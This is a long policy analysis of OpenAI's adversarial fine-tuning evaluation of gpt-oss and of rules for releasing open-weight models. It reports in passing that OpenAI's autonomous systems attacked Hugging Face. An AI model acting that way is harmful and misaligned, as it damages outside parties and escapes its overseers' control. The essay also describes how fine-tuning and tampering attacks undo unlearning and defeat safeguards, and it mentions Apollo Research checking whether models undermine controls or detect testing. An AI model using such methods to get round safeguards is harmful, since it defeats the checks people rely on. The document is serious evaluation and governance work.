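The result can depend on the choice of baseline. On Tacit Knowledge, o3 scored about 77 percent, while one expert baseline is 63 percent and the other is 80 percent. METR counts o3 as having beaten the experts on three of four biology evaluations, which is true only with the lower baseline. OpenAI published both baselines without saying which one counts towards High.

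In the model card, OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score as an "indicative threshold" for TroubleshootingBench. But it has not said how much weight it gives this test, or whether a model that passed it and failed ProtocolQA would be rated High.

OpenAI described its internal thresholds for biology and chemistry as "pre-registered". Pre-registration means writing down in advance what result will count, so that nobody can change it after seeing the scores. Its value depends on someone else being able to check the date and wording. There is no sign that OpenAI changed its thresholds, but outsiders can't confirm that it didn't. OpenAI also hasn't explained how a fixed threshold combines with a holistic judgment. If the Safety Advisory Group can overrule the threshold, readers would need to know when and why.

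METR would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds and not revise them for every new model. It acknowledges that this is difficult when a developer adds new tests, as OpenAI did with TroubleshootingBench. As a compromise, developers could update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluations. This seems a modest request, because an attacker could learn almost nothing about making a pathogen from a percentage on a test. The usual reason for secrecy in biology therefore hardly applies, although a developer might worry that publishing a threshold would encourage people to train models to score just below it.

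OpenAI asked METR to judge whether its reasons for the thresholds were clear and whether it had elicited the evidence properly, but not whether the reasons were valid. Even if the thresholds were published, someone would still have to establish that they were in the right place, meaning that a model below them gives novices little help.

### What METR was allowed to publish

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. In discussing how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria, METR had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference.

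The differences may have been harmless, and some change was expected because METR had asked for clearer text. But the deletion affected the subject METR criticized most, and readers can't judge for themselves whether it mattered.

OpenAI has since published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. The agreements require assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and they treat unreleased models, their outputs and the terms of the agreement as confidential. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and it never ties payment to the result.

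An agreement like this can still produce useful criticism. METR published its complaint about the thresholds, disclosed the edit and described the limits of its work, but OpenAI had the final say over what appeared.

### What a methodology review can establish

METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI used a reasonable method and corrected several weaknesses before the final test. The advice also made the test harder to pass, which counts in OpenAI's favour because a company that only wanted a reassuring result would have had little reason to add training data aimed at the model's weakest skill.

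The review is much weaker evidence for the scores themselves. METR did not run the fine-tuned gpt-oss or try training it a different way. It probably would not have found a mistake in OpenAI's training code by reading a description. SecureBio's separate evaluation partly fills this gap for biology, but SecureBio tested the version OpenAI had made, so it could not show whether another team would have made a more dangerous one.

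After the weights were public, the paper by Wallace and colleagues also went through academic peer review. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it as a poster for its 2026 meeting. Reviewers judge whether a paper makes a sound and useful contribution to research, so acceptance is some evidence that the method is worth building on. They do not normally rerun large experiments or decide whether a model is safe to publish.

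### Embedded assessments in 2026

Since then, OpenAI has begun to let some assessors work inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. Other AI companies made similar commitments that month, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors. They include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

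On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors. All four study how AI models behave or work internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that, depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved during training, and may talk with the staff responsible.

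METR and Apollo Research will have far more access than the reviewers of gpt-oss received. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo Research explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them and assess whether OpenAI would notice.

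Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such agreement. Transluce staff will work on site at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026, with access to several models and their raw reasoning. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

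OpenAI keeps considerable control over publication. It can ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow confidential evidence to be redacted, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo Research can both tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions.

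Critics say the access falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

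The new assessments also address a different danger. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because the model may already have caused harm inside the company. With gpt-oss, the concern was what other people could do with the weights after release. None of the published plans for the four assessors includes repeating malicious fine-tuning or checking an open-weight release.

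Similar access would still have answered some of METR's questions about gpt-oss. An assessor inside OpenAI could have watched the fine-tuning, chosen which transcripts to read and seen the thresholds before the results came in. Even if OpenAI had kept the thresholds out of the public report, the assessor could have confirmed that they existed and that nobody had changed them.

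## What a passing result shows about the worst case

OpenAI tried some ways of raising gpt-oss's capabilities, but attackers are free to try others. Even an assessor who had watched every step of OpenAI's test therefore could not have concluded that nobody would ever make the model dangerous. How reassuring a pass is depends on how likely it is that one of those other ways works better.

### Why the best score is a lower bound

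Suppose an attacker has a budget b, which covers money, computing power, data and skill. Let A(b) be the set of all alterations this attacker could make to the model, and let s(a) be the model's score on a test of dangerous capability after alteration a. The worst case is the highest score anywhere in that set:

W(b) = max s(a), over every a in A(b)

Nobody can try the whole of A(b), because it includes every choice of training data, training method and tools, in every combination. A tester tries a much smaller set, T, and reports the best result:

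L = max s(a), over every a in T

If the attacker could also have made every alteration in T, L cannot be higher than W(b), so the tester's best score is a lower bound on the worst case.

Suppose the threshold is 60. If a tester gets the model to 65, that shows an attacker could do the same, unless the score was a fluke or the model cheated. Getting it to 52 shows only that the worst case is at least 52, and someone else might still be able to take the model to 80.

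Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the developer releases the model that scored 52, and a year later someone publishes a method that adds 10 points. The model now scores 62, which is over the threshold. The tester's 52 is still a correct lower bound, but the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. If the tester had measured 35, the same method would have raised the score only to 45.

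Gains of roughly this size do occur. Training gpt-oss to browse the web added 8.4 points on Tacit Knowledge, though only 0.9 on TroubleshootingBench. A tester who had not thought to train the model to browse would have missed these gains.

Developers don't always distinguish lower bounds from upper bounds. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI writes that its hacking scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", but it also says the biology tests were designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities". Tse and colleagues likewise write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary testing. Tampering can raise the lower bound substantially, making it a better estimate of the worst case, but the result is still a lower bound.

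Some of what OpenAI tried with its private data and training system may lie outside A(b) for a realistic attacker. OpenAI's best score could even be higher than the true worst case for a weak attacker. But this is a judgment about how OpenAI compares with attackers, not a result of the test.

A pass is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often the test would catch a dangerous model. In an invented example, a model is as likely to be dangerous as not, and the test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models. If the testers catch 80 percent of dangerous models, a flagged model has a 94 percent chance of being dangerous, and a model that passes has a 17 percent chance. Poor elicitation mostly weakens the evidence from a pass. If less skilled testers catch only 40 percent of dangerous models, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls only to 89 percent, but the chance that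 a passing model is dangerous rises to 39 percent.

### How far a test can fall short

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much the choice of attack matters. They tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The versions had been through one of eight kinds of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. They tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model or its internal workings. They measured success with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Guessing scores about 25 percent.

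The original model scored 70 percent. The most successful unlearning method lowered its score to 26 percent. The best of the five prompt attacks raised that only to 28 percent, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66 percent. A tester who tried only the prompt attacks would have reported that the knowledge was gone.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also ran its own attacks, which most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat those in 60 cases. This is good support for OpenAI's decision to fine-tune gpt-oss instead of only prompting it.

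In the study, three underlying patterns explained 89 percent of the variation in how well the attacks worked, so a tester may learn a lot about untried attacks by trying a few of different kinds. However, all 65 versions came from one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

Two testers can also disagree when they use the same method. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a defence against fine-tuning and described it as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks its developers considered. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues reran three of those attacks on the published model with the original code and settings, repeating each five times and changing only the random element in the training. The original results fell within the range they found. But in the most successful run of each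 attack, the model's score on WMDP-Bio rose from about the level of guessing to above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's score.

The original testers had reported their results correctly, but results vary widely between runs, and an attacker can do many runs and keep the best model. This matters for gpt-oss because Wallace and colleagues describe one reinforcement learning run for the biology model and don't report repeating it with different random seeds. Their confidence intervals reflect uncertainty in that model's scores, not how much better another run might have turned out.

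How a tester asks the questions can also affect the score. Qi and colleagues took an earlier version of the same defended model, put the questions in a chat format and had people or another model read its full answers. The defended model's score rose from about 25 percent to more than 45 percent without retraining. They also found that the defence had cut the model's score on a standard set of school mathematics problems from 74 percent to below 5. OpenAI had checked gpt-oss for this kind of damage after its anti-refusal training.

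Later work has found the same weakness in other defences. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested models built to resist fine-tuning. The usual evaluation had left out well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. When the researchers included them, attack success rates rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of resistance to tampering.

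OpenAI's result doesn't depend on such defences, because OpenAI assumed that an attacker would remove the model's refusals and removed them itself. The defences would matter much more for a stronger model that could pass only if its safeguards withstood attack. The tester would then have to show that no affordable attack defeats the safeguards, which is harder than showing that the model lacks a skill even when it doesn't refuse.

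Researchers have begun to build common tools for adversarial fine-tuning tests. *TamperBench* (2026) brings many attacks and defences into one framework and measures harmful behaviour and general ability after tampering. *TamperTest* adds measurements throughout fine-tuning, whereas earlier evaluations usually took them only before and after. These tools make results easier to compare, but Casper and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows which attacks a test must include and which are redundant.

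### How strong the gpt-oss pass is

A pass is more convincing if the margin is wide, the tester tried different kinds of methods, and further effort had stopped raising the score.

The gap between gpt-oss and experts varies greatly between tests. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned model finished 25.8 points below the experts, and OpenAI's training raised its score by only 1.7 points. To close that gap, a new method would have to be many times as effective as everything OpenAI tried. On Tacit Knowledge, the model finished 4.3 points below the experts' consensus after gaining 7.7, so another gain of that size would take it past them. On Gryphon Free Response, it was already far above the expert score.

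TroubleshootingBench lies in between, with a gap of 10.7 points, but it has only 52 questions. If each question counts as an independent trial, chance could shift a score of 25.7 percent by up to about 12 points in either direction, which is more than the gap. The same calculation for ProtocolQA gives about 8 points, much less than its gap. The biology pass therefore depends even more on ProtocolQA than it appears to from the scores alone.

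OpenAI tried a wider range of methods for hacking than for biology. For hacking, it went beyond reinforcement learning in several ways but gained little. For biology, it varied the data and tools but used reinforcement learning throughout, and it reports adding only the consensus vote.

The flat consensus result shows only that more voting would not have helped on Tacit Knowledge. The right answer might still have appeared in a minority of attempts, where a good judge model could have picked it out. Wallace and colleagues list selection by a judge model among the methods that might raise scores. In hacking, letting the model choose among its own proposed next steps produced only small gains, which suggests that it was poor at evaluating its own proposals, though a different model might do better.

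At least one score was still rising. On Gryphon Free Response, specialist biology training added 4.6 points, slightly more than browsing had added before it. The estimate of 367 attempts also assumes that the hacking score keeps rising. The evidence that further effort would achieve little is good for protocol debugging, where nothing worked, but weaker elsewhere.

### What better data and tools might add

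Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, and they describe their training data as relatively small and incomplete in coverage. The hacking data, for example, covered cryptography well but included no real zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the maker). Someone with years of private records from real break-ins could train the model on material that OpenAI did not have.

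The small gains from OpenAI's data don't show whether more data would help. Training on a quarter, half and all of the data could test this, by showing whether the score still rises between half and all. Wallace and colleagues plot a biology score against the number of training steps, but not against the amount of data.

They also used simple tools. The model worked alone with a browser or a command line, although earlier research had shown that scaffolding (software built around the model) can improve results by tracking progress and handing parts of a task to other copies of the model. OpenAI told its reviewers that better scaffolding would add little. That is plausible for answering biology questions but less convincing for hacking, where better scaffolding might reduce the model's trouble with tools and time limits. Anyone can write scaffolding after release without changing the weights.

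### Would restoring the filtered data help?

OpenAI also did not resume pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a language model, when the model learns from enormous amounts of text. Before the original pre-training, OpenAI filtered out some harmful material, especially about hazardous biology, and roughly halved the data it took from several biology datasets. An attacker could try to put the missing knowledge back by resuming pre-training.

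To see whether reducing the biology data had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they removed the refusals from both, the two models did about equally well in biology, so the reduction seemed to have had little effect. The researchers concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains in safety, and that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

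An experiment published the same month had a very different result. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. Some models were trained on the full data. For others, the researchers removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In one version, a small language model then checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed between 8 and 10 percent of documents. Even with the second check, filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

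The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and showed no measurable loss in other areas. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a large amount in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. They think data is the more serious obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. They also accept that their attacks set only a lower bound on what others might achieve.

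The two findings conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues compared models that were identical except for the filtering, and they tried to remove nearly everything on the topic from the training data. OpenAI compared two different models, one of which was trained on about half as much biology data as it could have been. A model can learn a fact from half the documents that contain it. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of the filter matter, but note that developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

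The o4-mini comparison is also a problematic basis for dismissing renewed pre-training because it tested the effect of halving ordinary biology data, not of removing the most hazardous documents. Most of OpenAI's tests are harmless proxies, so they might not show what the model lost when those documents were removed, or what it would regain if they were restored. Wallace and colleagues list restoring them as something that could raise the model's capabilities further, which seems the safer assumption.

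Research in 2026 makes it less likely that filtering works only in small models. *DETER* (2026), a paper on building tamper resistance into pre-training, describes work by Rathi and Radford, who filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that the effect was stronger in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins reduced performance on tasks about viruses, usually more so in larger models. Neither result comes from a model like gpt-oss, but both suggest that the weak effect OpenAI found was due more to its choice of filter or comparison than to model size.

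O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when given one. A defence added after training prevented this, but no combination they tried held up once the tester both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A developer who relies on filtering therefore has to test with search tools switched on, because a search could return such a passage. O'Brien and colleagues add that if dangerous information is that easy to find, a person could also look it up without a model, so the model's contribution may be small.

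### What the tests leave out

Even the true value of W(b) would be a test score, while the harm depends on what people could do with the model. A low score on one of the proxies Wallace and colleagues used is reassuring if every route to a weapon requires the step that the proxy represents. But if a novice could pay a trained technician to debug the experiments, a model that was bad at debugging might still provide the other help the novice needed.

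Stand-ins can also make a model look more capable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46 percent, without any knowledge of biology. They had to remove questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. OpenAI reduced this problem by using written answers for several of its tests.

How much a model helps in practice also depends on its reliability, which test scores may not show. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b answered wrongly 78 percent of the time when it could not browse. An expert might notice such errors, but a novice following instructions for a dangerous procedure often would not. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated scores as the only measure of risk, although error rates and ease of use also affect how much a model helps. This omission may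 well have made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, but it would make a more reliable model with the same scores look less dangerous than it was.

OpenAI did not test for some dangers. Its conclusion covers biology and chemistry, but all five evaluations listed for this category in the model card are about biology. The training data included chemistry, so some of the skill may carry over, but a pass in biology is only indirect evidence about chemical weapons. Tse and colleagues also set limits for large-scale persuasion and manipulation, but OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning for these. Wallace and colleagues accept that gpt-oss may have unintended effects in areas they did not measure.

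### What can change after release

Even if a tester had found the exact worst case in August 2025, it would not have stayed the same. As computing gets cheaper and researchers publish better methods, the same budget buys more, so A(b) grows. Better models also produce better training data. OpenAI used o3 to create its training data on faulty protocols, and an attacker could later do the same with a stronger model.

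Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change a model's training, tools or form of release. That doesn't cover new methods published by others, so a developer could also retest old models at regular intervals. Retesting would show how far earlier tests had fallen short, and so how much margin the next model needs, though it would not bring back weights already released.

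Tse and colleagues also propose building the margin into the threshold, so that an open-weight model counts as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. In the invented example, a developer who set the threshold at 60 for closed models might set it at 45 for open ones, and the model that scored 52 would fail. The paper doesn't specify the size of the margin, but would have developers judge it from the likely attackers, the ways people will use the model and how well society can cope with misuse. A fixed margin would be easier to check but hard to choose, because judging by the gpt-oss scores, ten points would be generous for protocol debugging and barely enough for Tacit Knowledge.

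Qi and colleagues recommend limiting the claim instead. They compare safeguards to safes, which manufacturers can have certified against a defined attack. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. A similar statement about gpt-oss would need to include the budget, the methods, the tests, the date and what the test excluded.

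One such exclusion is METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss and publishes the result. The start-up may spend far more than the attacker's budget b, and it has no reason to hide what it is doing. The start-up and an attacker who only removes the refusals can together produce an outcome that neither would have produced alone and that lies outside the A(b) OpenAI examined.

The start-up might even remove the safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on harmless text quickly weakened the defences they had added after the initial training, though it did not restore the knowledge they had filtered out before it.

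A developer can't predict every company that will build on its model, but it could test a plausible case by training a copy for legitimate biological research, removing its refusals and measuring it again. OpenAI's biology training partly resembled this, since much of the data was ordinary scientific questions, but OpenAI did only a limited amount of extra training on a finished model. A company whose business depended on the result might train for much longer, on laboratory records that OpenAI has never seen.

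## Comparing a new model with those already public

In August 2025, the biology start-up in METR's example could have downloaded and retrained another open-weight model instead of gpt-oss. The second half of OpenAI's case for the release is that even a dangerous model adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable one.

Wallace and colleagues write that they gave this marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public.

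### How gpt-oss compared with other open models

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528 (the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's reasoning model). It added two other Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, when they came out partway through the study. OpenAI writes in the model card that these two models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of open models. The result of the comparison therefore depended partly on timing, because the baseline rose during testing.

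On Gryphon Free Response, fine-tuned gpt-oss was within the margin of error of all three models. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly higher than DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat all three by a statistically significant margin both before and after fine-tuning. SecureBio, which had time to compare fine-tuned gpt-oss only with DeepSeek's model, found it about 3 to 5 points better on average.

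The leading models of the time had similar scores on some tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best open and closed models came within five points of the human experts on Tacit Knowledge.

So gpt-oss clearly led on one of OpenAI's four main tests. That test measures how well a model diagnoses failed experiments, the skill on which OpenAI's biology result most depends. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release may add a small amount of new capability without significantly advancing what open models can do. This seems fair, because gpt-oss still scored well below the experts on that test, but the researchers don't say how large a lead they would have considered significant.

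OpenAI assessed marginal risk only in biology. For hacking, it compared gpt-oss with o3 but not with any open model, so its results don't show whether the release advanced the hacking abilities of open models.

### Which way the comparison leaned

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three Chinese models and ran them without browsing. When the models refused to answer Gryphon Free Response, the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers. They therefore compared a version of gpt-oss that they had made as dangerous as they could with rivals that were more or less as published. This underestimates what an attacker could get out of the rivals and so exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to the risk, which biases the comparison against release.

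OpenAI argues that most differences in the setup favour gpt-oss, so a rival that still scores higher must be more capable. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't apply when gpt-oss scores higher, because its lead could come from the model or from the extra effort OpenAI put into it. On TroubleshootingBench, fine-tuning can't fully explain the lead, because gpt-oss was already ahead without it.

The same bias makes the rivals look safer than they are. Without browsing, Kimi K2 roughly matched the 75.7 percent that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored on Tacit Knowledge. Training gpt-oss to browse had added 8.4 points. If browsing had helped Kimi K2 as much, it would have scored about 84 percent, above the experts' consensus of 80. This is an extrapolation, and Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival. But it shows that a comparison can be reassuring about a new model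 while understating how dangerous the existing ones have become.

OpenAI attacked its own model, gpt-oss, harder than the others, which made it look more dangerous by comparison. If governments made this comparison a rule and let developers release any model that scored close to the best public one, developers would benefit from attacking rival models harder than their own. A fair rule would have to require the same attack on all the models.

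### The case for a marginal-risk rule

Governments could let a developer publish any model that is not meaningfully more dangerous than the best one already public. If four open models can each help an attacker as much as a fifth would, withholding the fifth protects almost nobody, because the attacker will download one of the four. It also deprives hospitals, researchers and small companies of a model they would have used. Some of them will use a rival model instead, perhaps one whose developer took less care over safety.

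A marginal rule is also easier to apply than an absolute one. An absolute threshold requires someone to decide what test score counts as dangerous. OpenAI has published an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, but it has not explained which results across all its biology tests would put a model at High. A marginal comparison needs only two models and the same set of tests, and once both models are public, anyone with the tests can check the result. This is an advantage for a standard that governments would have to apply to each other's companies.

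People make a similar argument about closed models. In a June Lawfare newsletter, Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made moot the debate over Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Restricting one model achieves less as the free alternatives improve, though how much less depends on how good they are.

Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They would compare a new model with existing ones to decide how much testing it needs, but they note that most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

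### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI raise the main objection themselves, warning that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High capability or beyond without any one of them being a clear jump. They therefore say developers should also consider absolute risk.

Suppose that the best public model scores 45 on a test of dangerous capability, that models become dangerous at 60, and that a developer may publish a model scoring up to 3 points more than the best public one. The first release scores 48. This becomes the new baseline, so the next may score 51, followed by 54, 57 and 60. The number of releases it takes is:

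n = (60 − 45) / 3 = 5

Each of the five developers can truthfully report that its model added little. They don't have to coordinate or break any rules. Several companies publish new models every few months, so the whole sequence could take less than a year. One company could also do it alone by training a model that scores 60 and publishing weaker versions first.

The baseline never falls, because nobody can withdraw published weights. It can rise without a new release if someone finds a better way to fine-tune an old model.

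Measurement error makes the problem worse. Suppose ten public models would all score 45 on a perfect test, but each measured score has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 51 by chance. A developer who uses that score as the baseline may publish a model that scores 54 instead of 48, although no model has improved.

A 3-point limit would also be hard to enforce with the tests OpenAI used. If two models each score about 45 percent, a tester would need roughly 2,100 independent questions to measure the difference between them with a margin of error of 3 points. Giving both models the same questions would reduce this number, but ProtocolQA has only 108.

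Some tests can't detect progress. Without hints, every model scored zero on OpenAI's cyber ranges, so a marginal rule based on those scores would have treated them as equal. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model also scored zero on CyScenarioBench, another hacking test, at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it a few months later, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has since done so too. Models may have been improving for some time before any scored a point.

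### Possible repairs

The simplest solution is a fixed ceiling, a score that no open-weight model may exceed, regardless of which models are already public. The ceiling should be below the danger level, because a tester's best score is only a lower bound on the worst case. In the example, a ceiling of 55 would allow the releases at 48, 51 and 54 but block the one at 57.

OpenAI's own thresholds could work this way. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It has few lasting ways to reduce them in an open-weight model, so High is close to an upper limit for release. Tse and colleagues also propose suspending the release of any model that crosses one of their red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes.

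A ceiling has two weaknesses. First, someone has to decide where danger begins, which a marginal rule avoids. Second, if a developer who ignores the ceiling publishes a model that scores 62, the ceiling would still stop everyone else from publishing models that score 56, although attackers could already download a higher-scoring one.

Another option is to freeze the baseline, so that developers compare every new model with the highest-scoring one that was public on a particular date. In the example, no model could score more than 48. But this is a ceiling that is harder to justify, because 48 reflects what was available on that date rather than where danger begins. If governments did freeze the baseline, they should freeze the list of models rather than their scores, and retest the old models with current methods. Otherwise, a better method of fine-tuning would make a new model look more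 dangerous than the old ones, even if it would raise all their scores equally.

Governments could also limit the total increase per year instead of per release. This would stop a company from splitting one large jump into several small ones. But developers would compete to use the year's allowance first, and the baseline would still reach 60 after five years. The delay would be useful only if defences improved in the meantime.

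| Rule in the example | Highest score it permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points above the best public model | 60 after five releases, then higher | It has no upper limit |
| Fixed ceiling of 55 | 55 | Developers outside the rule may exceed it |
| Frozen baseline of 45, plus 3 points | 48 | The limit depends on an arbitrary date |
| 3 points a year for all developers together | 60 after five years, then higher | Developers race to use the allowance |

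A fixed ceiling is the best of these, provided that it has an exception for when another developer's public model already exceeds it. In that case, a developer could publish a model that matched the best public one but did not beat it. Such releases would not raise the baseline, except through measurement error. Below the ceiling, a marginal comparison would still help in deciding how thoroughly to test a model.

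### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company led by Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, basing the decision mainly on marginal risk. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the release date as 15 July and the licence as Apache 2.0, which gpt-oss also uses. Even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of processor memory, so few people can run it at home. A smaller model, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July.

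Thinking Machines explained its decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Because neither model was among the most capable, the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It called staying behind the most dangerous models "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling might make harmful capabilities easier to use, for example because it handles images and audio or is easy to customise.

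Thinking Machines first ran three sets of internal evaluations. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested both what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered harmful requests more broadly, including tasks in which the model used tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in text, images and audio and across 17 languages. The company reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models in all three.

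Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to bring out dangerous capabilities in hacking and the same weapons fields. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model had detected it was being tested. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model responded to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide.

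Thinking Machines carried out a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case for its model Inkling, and credited OpenAI with the framework for such work. According to the model card, the company used versions with their refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. It concluded that releasing Inkling was not likely to add material risk.

This shows that another company can adopt the basic idea of OpenAI's test, but outsiders can check much less of the result. Neither Inkling's model card nor the company's article gives any scores from the fine-tuning study. Readers can see what each stage of training added to gpt-oss's biology scores, but not which models the company compared Inkling with on dangerous tasks, or how far it trailed or led them.

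The model card does give scores on ordinary benchmarks. The table shows some of them in percent, with a dash where the card gives no score.

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87.2 | 91.1 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 29.7 | 35.9 | 40.1 | 35.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 54.3 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 55.4 |
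| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 64.0 |
| MMMU Pro (questions with images) | 73.5 | 79.0 | – | – |

All three rivals beat Inkling on every test for which they have scores, which makes the company's conclusion plausible. Other open models could also already understand images, as Inkling does. This matters because OpenAI had counted gpt-oss's restriction to text in its favour, since a text-only model is of limited use in a laboratory. Inkling is the only open model in the card with scores for understanding audio, though audio probably matters less than images for laboratory work or hacking. However, general benchmarks are weak evidence about dangerous skills, and fine-tuning might affect the models differently.

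Inkling shows another way one open release can lead to the next. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. A public model can therefore help other developers catch up, as well as raise the score their models are allowed to reach under a marginal rule.

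### Staged release

Thinking Machines also proposes releasing more powerful models in stages. A developer could first give a limited group monitored access to the model on the developer's servers, then extend that access to the public, and only later publish the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes staged release as a way to find weaknesses before a model becomes widely available.

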